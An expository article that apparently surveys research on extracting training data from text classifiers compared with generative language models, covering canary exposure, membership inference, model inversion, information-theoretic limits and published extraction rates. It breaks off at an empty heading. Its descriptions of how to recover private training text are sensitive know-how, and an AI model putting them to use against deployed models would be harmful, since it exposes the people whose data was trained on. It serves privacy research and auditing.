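# Training-data extraction from text classifiers compared with generative language models

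## Text classifiers, generative models and what counts as extraction

Training-data extraction is the recovery of training text from a trained machine-learning model. Most research on it concerns generative language models, the kind behind chatbots and text completion. These models sometimes output passages from their training data, which may include personal details such as a phone number. A text classifier takes in a text and returns only a label, such as spam or not spam, a positive or negative review, or the department that should handle a customer's message. Because a classifier doesn't generate text, it is much less obvious that anyone could recover its training text.

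Classifiers often learn from private material such as emails, support requests and medical notes. Chatbots can also classify text, but they have not replaced small dedicated models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons that dedicated models are still more stable and need less computation when the set of labels is fixed.

### Three training objectives

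All these models work on text that software has split into tokens, which are words or word fragments. Training adjusts a model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce a loss, which is a penalty for poor predictions. Extraction depends most on which predictions the loss penalises.

A generative model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Multiplied together, those predictions give the probability of the whole text:

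P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so every token adds its own term. If a training text contains a PIN, each digit is at some point the correct prediction, and training raises its probability.

A masked model fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The best-known example is Google's BERT, described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Training picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of these with a blank symbol, swaps some for random tokens and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss counts only the picked positions, so the model is still trained to predict text, but only a sample of it in each pass. If each digit of a four-digit PIN is one token, there is about a 52% chance (0.85⁴) that a given pass picks none of them.

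Developers usually build a classifier from a masked model. In the method of Devlin and colleagues, every input begins with a special token, and the network's final output at that position is a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The developer adds a label head, a matrix with one row per label, which turns the vector into one raw score, or logit, per label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is −log P(y | x), where x is the text and y its correct label. A head for ten labels adds only 7,680 weights to BERT's 110 million, but training adjusts all of them. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) still uses this method, with a five-label head on ModernBERT, a newer model of the same family with 395 million weights.

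In the classifier's loss the text appears only as the condition. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, give this as the reason why extraction methods built for generative models do not carry over: the objective involves no language modelling among the tokens of the input. An identity that Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, use in comparing the objectives makes the gap plain:

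log P(x, y) = log P(x) + log P(y | x)

A model of text x and label y together has to fit both log P(x) and log P(y | x). An ordinary classifier fits only log P(y | x), so it lacks the term that would reward it for predicting the digits of a PIN in the text.

A BERT classifier has two training sets. It is trained first to predict masked tokens in Wikipedia and a large collection of books, then to predict labels on a set of labelled examples. The sensitive text is usually in the labelled set, which is smaller and often private, so researchers who claim to have extracted "training data" from a classifier should specify which set the text came from.

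The other complication is that a model can assign labels without having a classifier's training objective. Kasa and colleagues also train generative classifiers, which place the label before the text, learn to predict every token, and then pick the label under which the text is most probable. For extraction purposes, these are generative models. A chatbot fine-tuned to write the label as its reply is harder to categorize. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a common set-up in which the loss covers only the reply. The input text still affects the predictions and the weight updates.

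### What each model returns

Suppose a training set contains the sentence "my pin code is 4271" with the label "banking". (The opening words come from Parikh, Dupuy and Gupta (2022), in *Canary Extraction in Natural Language Understanding Models*, who planted sentences of this form in the training data of a model for voice commands.)

With a generative model, the attacker types "my pin code is" and reads whatever text it generates next, such as "4271", "1234" or "not working".

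With a classifier, the attacker submits the full sentence and gets back scores or a label. In an invented case with three labels, the logits might be 5.1 for "banking", 0.3 for "travel" and −1.2 for "weather". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.990, 0.008 and 0.002. A service that hides its scores returns only the label, "banking". The words "my pin code is" would very likely get the same label without any digits, and no query can make the model output the digits. The attacker can only submit "my pin code is 0000", then 0001, and so on up to 9999, and check whether the score for "banking" stands out at 4271. Whether there is any reason to expect it to stand out is a theoretical question.

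### Four things called memorisation

Papers on this subject use "memorisation" for at least four different findings, and switching between these meanings causes a lot of confusion.

A model has memorised an example's label if it predicts that label only because the example was in its training data. Suppose an annotator mistakenly labelled the PIN sentence "weather". If the trained model answers "weather", and a model trained in the same way without that example answers "banking", the first has memorised the label. This is not necessarily a fault. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites Feldman's result that some label memorisation is necessary for nearly optimal accuracy on new data. The model has retained a link from a text to a label, and an attacker has to supply the text to find it. Some quirk of the sentence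 may be enough to trigger the link, so the weights may not determine all four digits of the PIN.

A membership signal is any systematic difference between a model's outputs on its training texts and its outputs on other texts. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a text uses this signal to decide whether the text was in the training data. *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers* (2026) traces the usual intuition to work on overfitting, in which a model that generalises poorly has a lower loss on its training examples than on others. In the simplest attack, the attacker sets a loss threshold, such as the average training loss, and labels every text below it a member. For the PIN sentence, the classifier's loss is −ln 0.990, or about 0.01. Attacks that use more computation train shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target trained with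 and without particular examples, to learn what outputs to expect in each case. Researchers often report an attack's AUROC, which measures how well it separates members from non-members, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Membership can itself be sensitive, and NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease.

A good membership test can still leave an attacker far from extraction. An attacker looking for a four-digit PIN could test all 10,000 candidates, but a test that wrongly accepts 1% of non-members will accept about 100 wrong PINs and may miss the right one. Ordinary prose has too many candidates to test, because twenty tokens from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 make more than 10⁸⁹ possible texts.

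Unintended memorisation is the retention of training details that the task does not need. The term comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, along with the standard way to measure it. They plant a canary in the training data, an artificial text with a random part, such as "The random number is 281265017". Because the digits are random, nothing else in the data can help to predict them. After training, they score every value the random part could have taken and find the rank of the true one, with rank 1 for the most likely. Exposure converts the rank into bits:

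exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

There are 10,000 four-digit codes, and log₂ 10,000 is 13.29. If 4271 ranks first, its exposure is 13.29. If it ranks twelfth, its exposure is 13.29 − log₂ 12, or about 9.7. At rank 5,000, the middle of the list, its exposure is 1. Each halving of the rank adds one bit. An exposure of about 1, rather than 0, therefore indicates no memorisation, because a typical code that nobody planted ranks near the middle.

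With a generative model, an auditor ranks the codes by the probability the model assigns to the text. A classifier doesn't produce that probability, so the auditor has to use another score, most naturally the probability of "banking" when each code is placed in the sentence. The formula stays the same, but the scores now measure how strongly the classifier predicts the label instead of how likely the text is.

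Exposure also depends on the length of the list. In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew secret codes from 2⁴³ possibilities but ranked each against 19,999 sampled decoys. The highest possible exposure was therefore 14.29 bits, and a code reached it by ranking first in the sample, a much weaker result than ranking first among all possible codes.

Verbatim extractability means that an attacker can get the exact text, or a missing part of it, out of the model. This is the property that matters most to someone whose words are in the training data. High exposure makes extraction more likely but does not guarantee it. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the canary 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates and was about fifteen times as likely as the runner-up. But that ranking compared complete numbers, and the most likely digit to follow "The random number is" was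 0. A program that generated the number one digit at a time, always choosing the most probable next digit, would therefore have gotten the first digit wrong.

An attacker who can score whole candidates need not rely on generation, and Carlini and colleagues built a search that does this efficiently. But the secret still has to be at or very near the top of the model's ranking of candidates. With about 2³⁰ candidates, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. (The estimate comes from a fitted curve, so it can exceed the true maximum of 30.) The exposure needed for success rises with the number of candidates. In models trained on the emails of the energy company Enron, the search recovered a social security number with an exposure of 32 but missed a credit card number with an exposure of 36, because sixteen digits allow ten million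 times as many candidates as nine.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) points out that a rank can also be read as a number of guesses. If a PIN is at rank 12, an attacker guessing in rank order will find it on the twelfth try. This is strong evidence of memorisation, and a practical threat wherever the attacker can check twelve guesses, but it still leaves the attacker with a shortlist. Picking the top entry from a list can count as extraction only if the list covers every possible value of the secret and the attacker used the model's scores to narrow it.

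Model inversion is a different attack that is often confused with extraction. The attacker searches for inputs to which the model gives a high score for a chosen label. For "banking", the search might produce "transfer balance account pin", a phrase typical of the class that no customer ever wrote. NIST says that inversion yields representatives of a class and cannot directly reconstruct the training data. In *Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define the term more broadly to include the recovery of training examples, but they also find that the usual result is representative examples, attributes or a subset of the data. They also describe a failure in image models, where an unguided search drifts to inputs that score very highly but don't look like anything recognizable.

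Terms for these attacks are used inconsistently, so an attack's name can mislead. NIST reserves "training data extraction" for generative models and uses "data reconstruction" for models that predict labels. Parikh and colleagues call their attack on a label-predicting model an inversion attack, although it is an attempt at extraction because its goal is to recover the exact digits of a planted sentence. It is safer to classify an attack by whether it recovered the exact words of a particular training text than by its name.

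### Levels of access

How much an attacker can learn depends on which outputs the model's owner exposes. The hard label, which is "banking" for the PIN sentence, reveals the least because it changes only if a different code makes the classifier choose another label. Probabilities are more useful because they can shift slightly with each code even when the label stays the same, and because the attacker can compute the loss from them. Some services return the logits, which are the raw scores before softmax.

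An attacker who has the weights can compute all of these outputs as well as gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the loss. The attacker can use the gradients to guide a search instead of trying candidates blindly. Generative models also come with different levels of access. Some services return only the generated text, others add token probabilities, and the developers of open models publish the weights.

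Someone who can add records to the training data, as the customers of many companies can, may still see only hard labels from the trained model. NIST lists control of training data as a separate capability from sending queries. Adding records can also serve an honest purpose. Elmahdy and colleagues consider a person who plants odd sequences in their own data and later checks whether a company's model has used them without permission.

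The usual terms "black-box" and "white-box" hide some of these differences. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" for anyone who can download the weights. NIST uses it for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and calls an attacker who has the weights but not the data "gray-box". "Black-box" can mean that the attacker receives only hard labels in one paper and full probabilities in another. An experiment is easier to judge when its write-up lists the outputs the attacker received.

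### Controls for a claim of extraction

Suppose a researcher reports that an attack on a classifier recovered the code 4271. Before that counts as extraction, other explanations have to go.

Luck is the easiest to rule out, provided the researcher calculates how often blind guessing would succeed. Parikh and colleagues put this rate at 1 in 10,000 for one guess at four digits. More guesses raise the rate. Elmahdy and colleagues counted an attempt at a missing word as a success if the word appeared anywhere among the attack's top candidates. They had drawn their canaries from about 17,000 words, so a random list of 100 would contain the right word 0.58% of the time, and a list of 200 would contain it 1.17% of the time. A success rate is nearly meaningless without the number of guesses. Partial credit also needs a baseline, since a random guess at a decimal digit is right one time in ten.

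A language model may rate a secret as likely even if it was not in the training data. *Truth Serum* (2022) gives the example of 123456, which any language model trained on a large dataset will tend to rate above 418463. A high score for 123456 is therefore weak evidence that the model was trained on it. An attacker can correct for this by comparing the target model's score with the scores from models trained without the secret. All the models rate 123456 highly, but only a model trained on 418463 gives that number an unusually high score. Attacks on classifiers need this comparison just as much. The word "savings" will raise a sentence's "banking" score in any competent classifier, so an attack that picks whichever word raises the score may produce "savings" even if no training text contained it in that place.

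A subtler error is to count an answer as extracted when it was already in the query. A language model that writes out a code may be copying it from the prompt rather than recalling it, so Schwarzschild and colleagues test their models with the code visible, with the code hidden, and with a different code in its place. A model that writes the substitute is copying, and only a correct answer with the code hidden is evidence of recall.

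The last control is to list what the attacker knew beforehand. This may be the most important control for classifiers, because attacks on them tend to start with a lot of prior knowledge. In Elmahdy and colleagues' attack, the attacker knew the label and at least seven of a canary's ten words. In Parikh and colleagues' attack, the attacker knew the weights, the label, the opening words and, for the PIN canaries, that every missing token was one of ten digits. If four missing tokens could be anything in a vocabulary the size of BERT's, finding them would take about 59 bits of information. Knowing that they are digits cuts this to 13, so the attacker has about 46 of the 59 bits before sending any queries.

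## Theory: what labels, probabilities and logits can carry about a training text

### How many bits an answer can hold

A classifier's answers seem to carry too little information to reveal a training text. A hard label chosen from C possible labels carries at most log₂ C bits, which is 1.6 bits for three labels and 6.6 bits for a hundred. Specifying a four-digit PIN takes 13.3 bits, and specifying a passage of twenty tokens from BERT's vocabulary takes up to 297.

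That limit applies to a single query, and attackers can usually send many, so a small output does not by itself protect the training text. With q queries, the limit is q × log₂ C bits. In principle, nine answers from a three-label classifier could identify a PIN, and 45 answers from a hundred-label classifier could identify the passage. Probabilities can carry more information than labels. Three probabilities that sum to one, each given to three decimals, can take 501,501 different combinations, or about 19 bits, so a single answer could hold a whole PIN.

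These are upper limits, and real answers can carry far less information. An answer carries information about a secret only if a different secret would have led to a different answer. Suppose one classifier was trained on a sentence containing the PIN 4271 and another on the same sentence with 8306. If both return "banking" for every query, even a million answers carry no information about the PIN. The attacker needs P(y | x) to differ between the true text and its near-copies, and the difference has to come from training on the true text.

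### When the opening words settle the label

In the sentence "my pin code is 4271", the first four words already point to "banking". Suppose that training on the sentence raised its "banking" logit by 0.02 and that the logits for "travel" and "weather" stay at 0.3 and −1.2 whatever the code. With invented numbers for three other codes, the scores might look like this:

| Code submitted | "banking" logit | Probability, four decimals | Probability, three decimals |
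|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 5.13 | 0.9903 | 0.990 |
| 4271 (in the training data) | 5.12 | 0.9902 | 0.990 |
| 1234 | 5.10 | 0.9900 | 0.990 |
| 8306 | 5.08 | 0.9898 | 0.990 |

With four decimals, the true code comes second because a quirk of 0000 unrelated to training slightly raises the classifier's confidence. With three decimals, all four codes tie. If all 10,000 codes tie, the attacker can only guess in random order, and the exposure is about 1, the value for no memorisation.

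Softmax causes much of this flattening. A small change in the "banking" logit changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. At p = 0.99, a change of 0.02 in the logit moves the probability by 0.0002. At p = 0.5, the same change would move it by 0.005, enough to show after the rounding.

More decimals would fix the rounding, but training also has little reason to treat 4271 differently in the first place. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct label's logit is p − 1, so at p = 0.99 its size is only 0.01. The classifier's whole remaining loss on the sentence is about 0.01, and it could fall to zero without the digits playing any part. A generative model that has not memorised the code pays ln 10, or 2.3, for each random digit. That adds up to 9.2 for the code, and memorising the digits is the only way to reduce it. (Some canary experiments on classifiers get around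 saturation by planting near-copies with other endings and other labels, so that the ending matters.)

### Telling examples apart without storing them

The digits might matter if the PIN sentence were mislabelled "weather", because the classifier would then have to classify it differently from the other banking sentences.

The classifier still doesn't have to store the wording. If no other training sentence about a PIN contains "42", it can label the sentence correctly by linking "pin" and "42" to "weather", without keeping the PIN's last two digits. Picking out one text from a thousand takes about ten bits, however long the texts are, while specifying a twenty-token passage may take 297.

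A similar gap appears in the number of weights needed to fit labels and to reconstruct inputs. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026) study a simple network in which only the last layer learns. It can fit the labels of n examples once it has about n trainable weights. Reconstructing the examples from the weights becomes possible when there are many more than d × n weights, where d is the number of values in each example. They trained networks on 100 images of frogs and trucks, each made of 3,072 values. The training error vanished at around 100 weights, but the reconstruction error dropped only at around 300,000. The attack needs access to the weights, and it searches over pixels, which vary smoothly, unlike words. Still, the results show that fitting labels can take far less capacity than storing inputs.

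### Why accurate classifiers memorise rare labels

Training could in principle ignore odd examples instead of memorising their labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why that can cost accuracy. His measure of label memorisation compares two training sets, S and S without example i:

mem(i) = Pr[correct label for xᵢ, trained on S] − Pr[correct label for xᵢ, trained on S without i]

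If a classifier gets an example right in 95% of training runs that include it and 20% of those that leave it out, the example's memorisation value is 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when this value is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The average value over a dataset is essentially the gap between training and test accuracy, so a classifier that scores 99% on its training texts and 90% on new ones has an average of about 0.09.

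His argument treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as complaints about one discontinued bank card. When their frequencies have a long tail, many subpopulations appear in the training set exactly once. Some of these are so rare that they will almost never come up again. Others each make up about 1 in n of all texts, where n is the size of the training set, and together they are common enough to affect accuracy. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two kinds, so the best strategy is to fit them all. This can include mislabelled examples, provided that the given label is still the most likely one on the available evidence.

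Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. A learner that fits these examples poorly has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate, which is about 15% with ten balanced classes.

Even so, a classifier could have the maximum memorisation value for the PIN sentence while retaining only the link from "pin" and "42" to "weather".

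### When a classifier has to encode whole examples

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks, every sufficiently accurate model must contain a large amount of information about its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

The mutual information I(X; M | P) is the number of bits by which seeing the model M reduces an observer's uncertainty about the training set X, when the observer already knows the distribution P that produced the data. Because knowing P means knowing every general pattern, these bits are all about the particular examples.

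One of their tasks is classification with many labels. Each example is a string of d bits. Each label has a hidden pattern, a small set of positions whose values are the same in every example of that label. The other bits are random. A learner with only one example of a label can't tell which of the example's bits belong to the pattern.

In their experiments, the strings have 1,000 bits, and each position has a 17% chance of belonging to the pattern. Two strings agree at about 585 positions on average if they have the same label and about 500 if they don't. The evidence for a shared label is therefore about 85 extra matches spread over the whole string, compared with random variation of about 16. A learner that stored only half the bits would have about 42 extra matches against random variation of 11, so it would be more likely to make mistakes when choosing among hundreds of labels.

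The argument about telling examples apart fails here because a short identifying mark lets the learner recognise the same text again, but not a new text of the same kind when it doesn't know which features define that kind. More data removes this problem. With about log d examples of a label, the learner can work out the pattern and store a few of its positions, so the model can be exponentially smaller.

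How much the model has to encode depends on the task. Brown and colleagues prove that a near-optimal model for predicting the next symbol in a sequence, a simplified form of language modelling, encodes a large subset of its examples almost completely. For the many-label task, they prove only that it encodes a constant fraction of the information, and their method cannot prove a fraction above about 72%. They conjecture that the true fraction is close to 100%.

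They do prove near-complete encoding for one two-label classification task, in which the model decides whether a binary number lies above or below a hidden threshold. Many of the inputs consist of the threshold's first few digits, then a 1, then zeros, so the correct label reveals the threshold's next digit. A model that has seen one long example needs all of that example's digits to label every shorter one correctly. An attacker could then recover the digits by submitting longer and longer prefixes and taking each hard label as the next digit. One bit per answer is enough because every digit determines the label of some input.

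The result from Brown and colleagues requires that examples mix useful with irrelevant information and that the learner can't distinguish the two. The PIN sentence does not fit the second condition well if the classifier was trained on hundreds of other banking sentences, because the digits are then plainly irrelevant. A label or topic with a single training example fits better, and Brown and colleagues point out that unique examples from small groups are also the most likely to be sensitive.

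It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary text. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language, although they expect weaker versions of the results to hold without it. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear whether the result generalises to more typical datasets. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds memorisation necessary for high-dimensional binary data, but in the case where the learner has only one relevant example.

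### Information in the weights and information in the answers

Even where these proofs apply, they concern only what the model contains. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds do not show whether an efficient attacker could extract the data.

The weights can hold information that never affects an answer. Even if the answers identify a text uniquely, finding it may be infeasible, because a practical search needs scores that improve as the guess gets closer. For example, a classifier might return "weather" for one exact twenty-token passage and "banking" for everything else. Its answers identify the passage, but a guess with nineteen correct tokens gets the same answer as a guess with none, so an attacker with no hints would have to search more than 10⁸⁹ candidates.

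The scores improved in this way in Brown and colleagues' experiments. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on 500 strings with 500 possible labels, then attacked labels that had exactly one training example. The attacker knew the label and could see the probabilities. One attack started from a random string and set each bit in turn to whichever value gave the target label the higher probability. It recovered every bit from logistic regression and 94% from the neural networks, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Another attack tested each bit in many random strings and took a majority vote. It recovered 98% from the neural networks but only 67% from logistic regression.

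One neural network stored information about its training examples before that information helped it classify new ones. After about 750 training steps, it still misclassified nearly all new examples of the labels it had seen once, but the attack already recovered almost 90% of the bits of those labels' training examples.

This is strong evidence that probabilities can reveal an entire training example, but the set-up was ideal for the attacker. The attack is a form of model inversion, and it recovered the training example because there was only one example for the input to resemble. If a text classifier has ten labels and thousands of texts per label, an attacker has much less reason to expect the attack to produce one particular text. The search is also harder, since each position has about 30,000 possible tokens instead of two possible bit values.

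### What a model of the text adds

A generative classifier also models the probability of the text, which gives an attacker another signal. Makroo, Kasa and colleagues analyse this signal for membership inference in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)* (2025). They idealise members as draws from the target model's distribution P and non-members as draws from a shadow model's distribution Q. An attack's advantage is the share of members it classifies as members minus the share of non-members it classifies as members. Under this idealisation, the best possible advantage equals the total variation distance TV(P, Q), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event.

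To split this distance, write each joint probability as a probability of the text times a probability of the label given the text, then add and subtract P(x)Q(y | x):

P(x, y) − Q(x, y) = P(x)[P(y | x) − Q(y | x)] + [P(x) − Q(x)]Q(y | x)

Take absolute values, sum over all texts and labels, and halve the result. The first term becomes the average distance between the two models' label predictions, which can be called B. The second becomes the distance between their distributions over texts, A, because the probabilities Q(y | x) sum to one for each text. The triangle inequality then gives

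|A − B| ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ A + B

If A is 0.3 and B is 0.1, the best attack has an advantage between 0.2 and 0.4.

Makroo and colleagues use this to explain why modelling P(x) raises the risk. They argue that A will always exceed B for a generative model because its training objective requires it to learn P(x). That doesn't follow, because A measures how far the two models disagree about texts, and two models that both learned the general distribution well would agree closely. The split identifies a possible source of additional leakage, but the amount depends on how strongly the model has memorised particular texts.

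Their second result concerns the outputs. For each label, a generative classifier computes a joint score, log P(x, y) = log P(x) + log P(y | x). The term log P(x) is the same for every label, so softmax cancels it:

P(x, y) / Σ P(x, y′) = P(x)P(y | x) / P(x) = P(y | x)

Suppose one text has joint scores of −40.0, −44.8 and −46.3 and another has −60.0, −64.8 and −66.3. Both get the probabilities 0.990, 0.008 and 0.002. Under the model, the first text is e²⁰, or almost 500 million, times as likely as the second, a ratio that can be calculated from the joint scores but not from the probabilities.

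An attacker who has the joint scores can apply softmax and run any attack designed for probabilities, so the joint scores are at least as revealing as the probabilities. They are more revealing when log P(x) adds a membership signal that the probabilities lack. For extraction, an attacker could also use them to rank all 10,000 versions of the PIN sentence by likelihood, as with an ordinary language model, even if every version has the same label probabilities.

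Makroo and colleagues also state a theorem that, for attackers who see only one number per query, a joint score beats a label probability whenever the two models differ sufficiently more in P(x) than in P(y | x). The proof in the 2025 version has a gap because it uses Pinsker's inequality, which gives an upper bound on total variation distance, as a lower bound. The claim also fails in simple cases. If every pair of text and label had a distinct label probability, that number would identify the pair, and no other score could do better. The result about full sets of scores does not depend on this theorem.

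### The logits of an ordinary classifier

Adding the same constant to all of a discriminative classifier's logits leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. The objective therefore does not tie their common offset to log P(x), so the logits are not joint scores. The gradients on the logits also sum to zero, so training can shift their average only as a side effect of other changes in the network.

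An attacker can compute probabilities from logits with softmax, so releasing logits never gives the attacker less information than releasing probabilities. But exact probabilities already reveal every difference between logits. In the original example, log(0.990/0.008) recovers the gap of 4.8 between "banking" and "travel". Exact logits add only the offset shared by all the logits, and whether that offset differs between training texts and other texts is an empirical question.

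Logits also have an advantage in practice because services round their outputs. The four PIN codes in the table have the same probability when rounded to three decimals, but their logits differ even when rounded to two. Makroo and colleagues report that logits also helped attackers in their transformer experiments, but the cancellation of log P(x) can't explain this for discriminative models.

### A toy comparison

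Makroo and colleagues tested their theory by comparing two simple classifiers on artificial data. Logistic regression is discriminative and fits P(y | x) directly. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is generative and fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, then derives the label from these distributions. Each example had one informative feature and between 15 and 255 noise features. The training sets had 50, 200 or 2,000 examples. The attacker saw either the highest label probability or, for LDA, the highest joint score.

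LDA's joint score revealed membership better than its label probability in nearly every setting, and the gap tended to grow with more noise features or fewer examples. Training examples lie closer than unseen ones to the class averages that LDA estimated from them, so the model assigns them a higher density, and the label probability loses part of that information.

The comparison between the two classifiers was less consistent, and it shows that a discriminative objective does not guarantee lower leakage. When the classes were close together, logistic regression's probabilities leaked less than LDA's. As the classes moved apart, logistic regression grew more confident and its probabilities leaked sharply more, until they leaked at least as much as LDA's. With balanced classes, wide separation and few noise features, they could leak at least as much as LDA's joint score.

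The order also changed when Makroo and colleagues replaced about 2% of the examples with extreme outliers. They still describe the joint score as the most revealing in most settings, but in their averages for balanced classes, logistic regression's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.59 for LDA's joint score and 0.58 for LDA's probabilities. All three are close to chance, and the true signal may be weaker because they counted any AUROC below 0.5 as if it were the same distance above 0.5.

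## Extraction from generative models: rates, repetition and model size

Extraction from generative language models is the standard for judging attacks on classifiers, because researchers have repeatedly recovered exact training text from these models. In some tests a model reproduces less than 1% of the passages tried, while one model has written out nearly all of a 304-page novel. Model size, the number of copies of a text in the training data, and the test method explain part of this range.

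### Sampling and prefix tests

An attacker who knows nothing about the training data can generate a large amount of text and pick out the passages that look memorised. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tried this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 40 GB of web pages. They compared each output's likelihood under GPT-2 with a separate estimate, such as its likelihood under another language model, so that stock phrases would rank lower. They took 100 candidates from each of 18 versions of the attack and confirmed, with OpenAI's help, that over 600 of the 1,800 were verbatim training text. In the best version, 67% of candidates were verbatim training text. One output contained a person's name, address, email address, and phone and fax numbers.

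The attack showed that GPT-2 had memorised particular passages exactly, including some that occurred in only one document, even though it had overfitted little on average. Its training loss was only about 10% below its loss on new text, and many researchers had assumed that a model with such a small gap would not leak training data.

In the other common procedure, the tester gives the model the beginning of a passage from the training data (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the exact words that follow (the suffix). Many tests use 50 tokens for each part and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For the PIN sentence, the prefix would be "my pin code is" and the suffix "4271".

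Prefix tests find far more memorised text than sampling does, because the tester prompts the model with passages from its training data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used these tests in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* to show that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. An outsider may not have those passages, so a real attack is most likely to work when the prefix is easy to guess, as with a form letter or a phrase like "my pin code is".

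### Why each correct token helps with the next

Extracting a 50-token suffix doesn't require testing every possible suffix, of which there are far too many, because the model generates one token at a time. In training, it learned to predict each token from the exact text before it. If it generates the first token correctly, the text so far matches what preceded the second token in training, and the same holds after each later correct token.

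Suppose a generative model has memorised the PIN 4271 well enough that the correct next digit is always the most probable one. An attacker who can see token probabilities compares the ten possible digits after "my pin code is", picks 4, and repeats this for each remaining digit. This takes 40 comparisons, whereas comparing every possible PIN would take 10,000. A classifier's label scores may not let an attacker work out the PIN one digit at a time.

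Each token's probability still has to be very high, because the probabilities multiply. If each token of a 50-token suffix has a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For 100 tokens it falls to 0.0027%.

A single wrong token can also make the rest of the output diverge from the training text. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes and colleagues follow one training passage through Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights. Each of the first 36 tokens of the true suffix was the model's most probable next token, but the 37th was the second most probable. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different token, and the output kept diverging from the original. With the correct 37th token, it would have produced the whole suffix, because each of the remaining 13 tokens was again the most probable. Random sampling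 produced the full suffix with a probability of 16.2%.

Longer prefixes also make extraction easier because they match the training context more specifically. In the 2022 tests by Carlini and colleagues, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

### Early findings, 2018 to 2023

The first systematic evidence came from canary tests in 2018. Carlini and colleagues also ran these tests on Google's Smart Compose, a production system trained on billions of sequences. Two years later, the attack on GPT-2 recovered ordinary text that nobody had planted as a test.

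In their 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on the same 825 GB of text. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of training passages that a model completed from a prefix by 19 percentage points. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so the trend is more informative than the absolute rates. To check that larger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

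The share of passages completed also rose with repetition, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies, across passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times. Models rarely reproduced text with only a few copies, but they sometimes did, so removing duplicates reduces leakage without eliminating it. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) also found a strong relationship between a sequence's number of copies and how often models regenerate it.

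Attacks like these soon worked against commercial products. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that $200 worth of queries to ChatGPT recovered more than 10,000 unique training examples, including whole poems and passages from novels.

### How many attempts extraction takes

Greedy decoding gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Many deployed models choose among likely tokens at random, so a user who repeats a prompt can get different text each time. Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts an extraction would take. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the tokens of the true suffix gives p, the chance that one attempt reproduces it. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

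1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 16.2%, as in the earlier example, an attacker needs about six attempts on average to extract the text, and 14 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting it. An auditor can calculate p in a single pass through the model, without generating any text.

On 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding recovered 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts, random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step could recover up to 9.04% and 16.07%, since passages containing any less probable token could never be generated. Greedy tests can therefore miss most of what a persistent attacker could extract, and they miss more passages in larger models. They can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate with sampling at every number of attempts.

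Greedy rates can instead overstate extraction for a user who makes only a few attempts. With Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing matched the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether a model could produce emails by luck over many attempts, using emails from a collection outside the training data. After 500,000 attempts, only 0.3% of these had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

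All these figures count only exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds substantially more extraction when near-exact copies are also counted. The increase varies with model size and the type of text.

### Whole books

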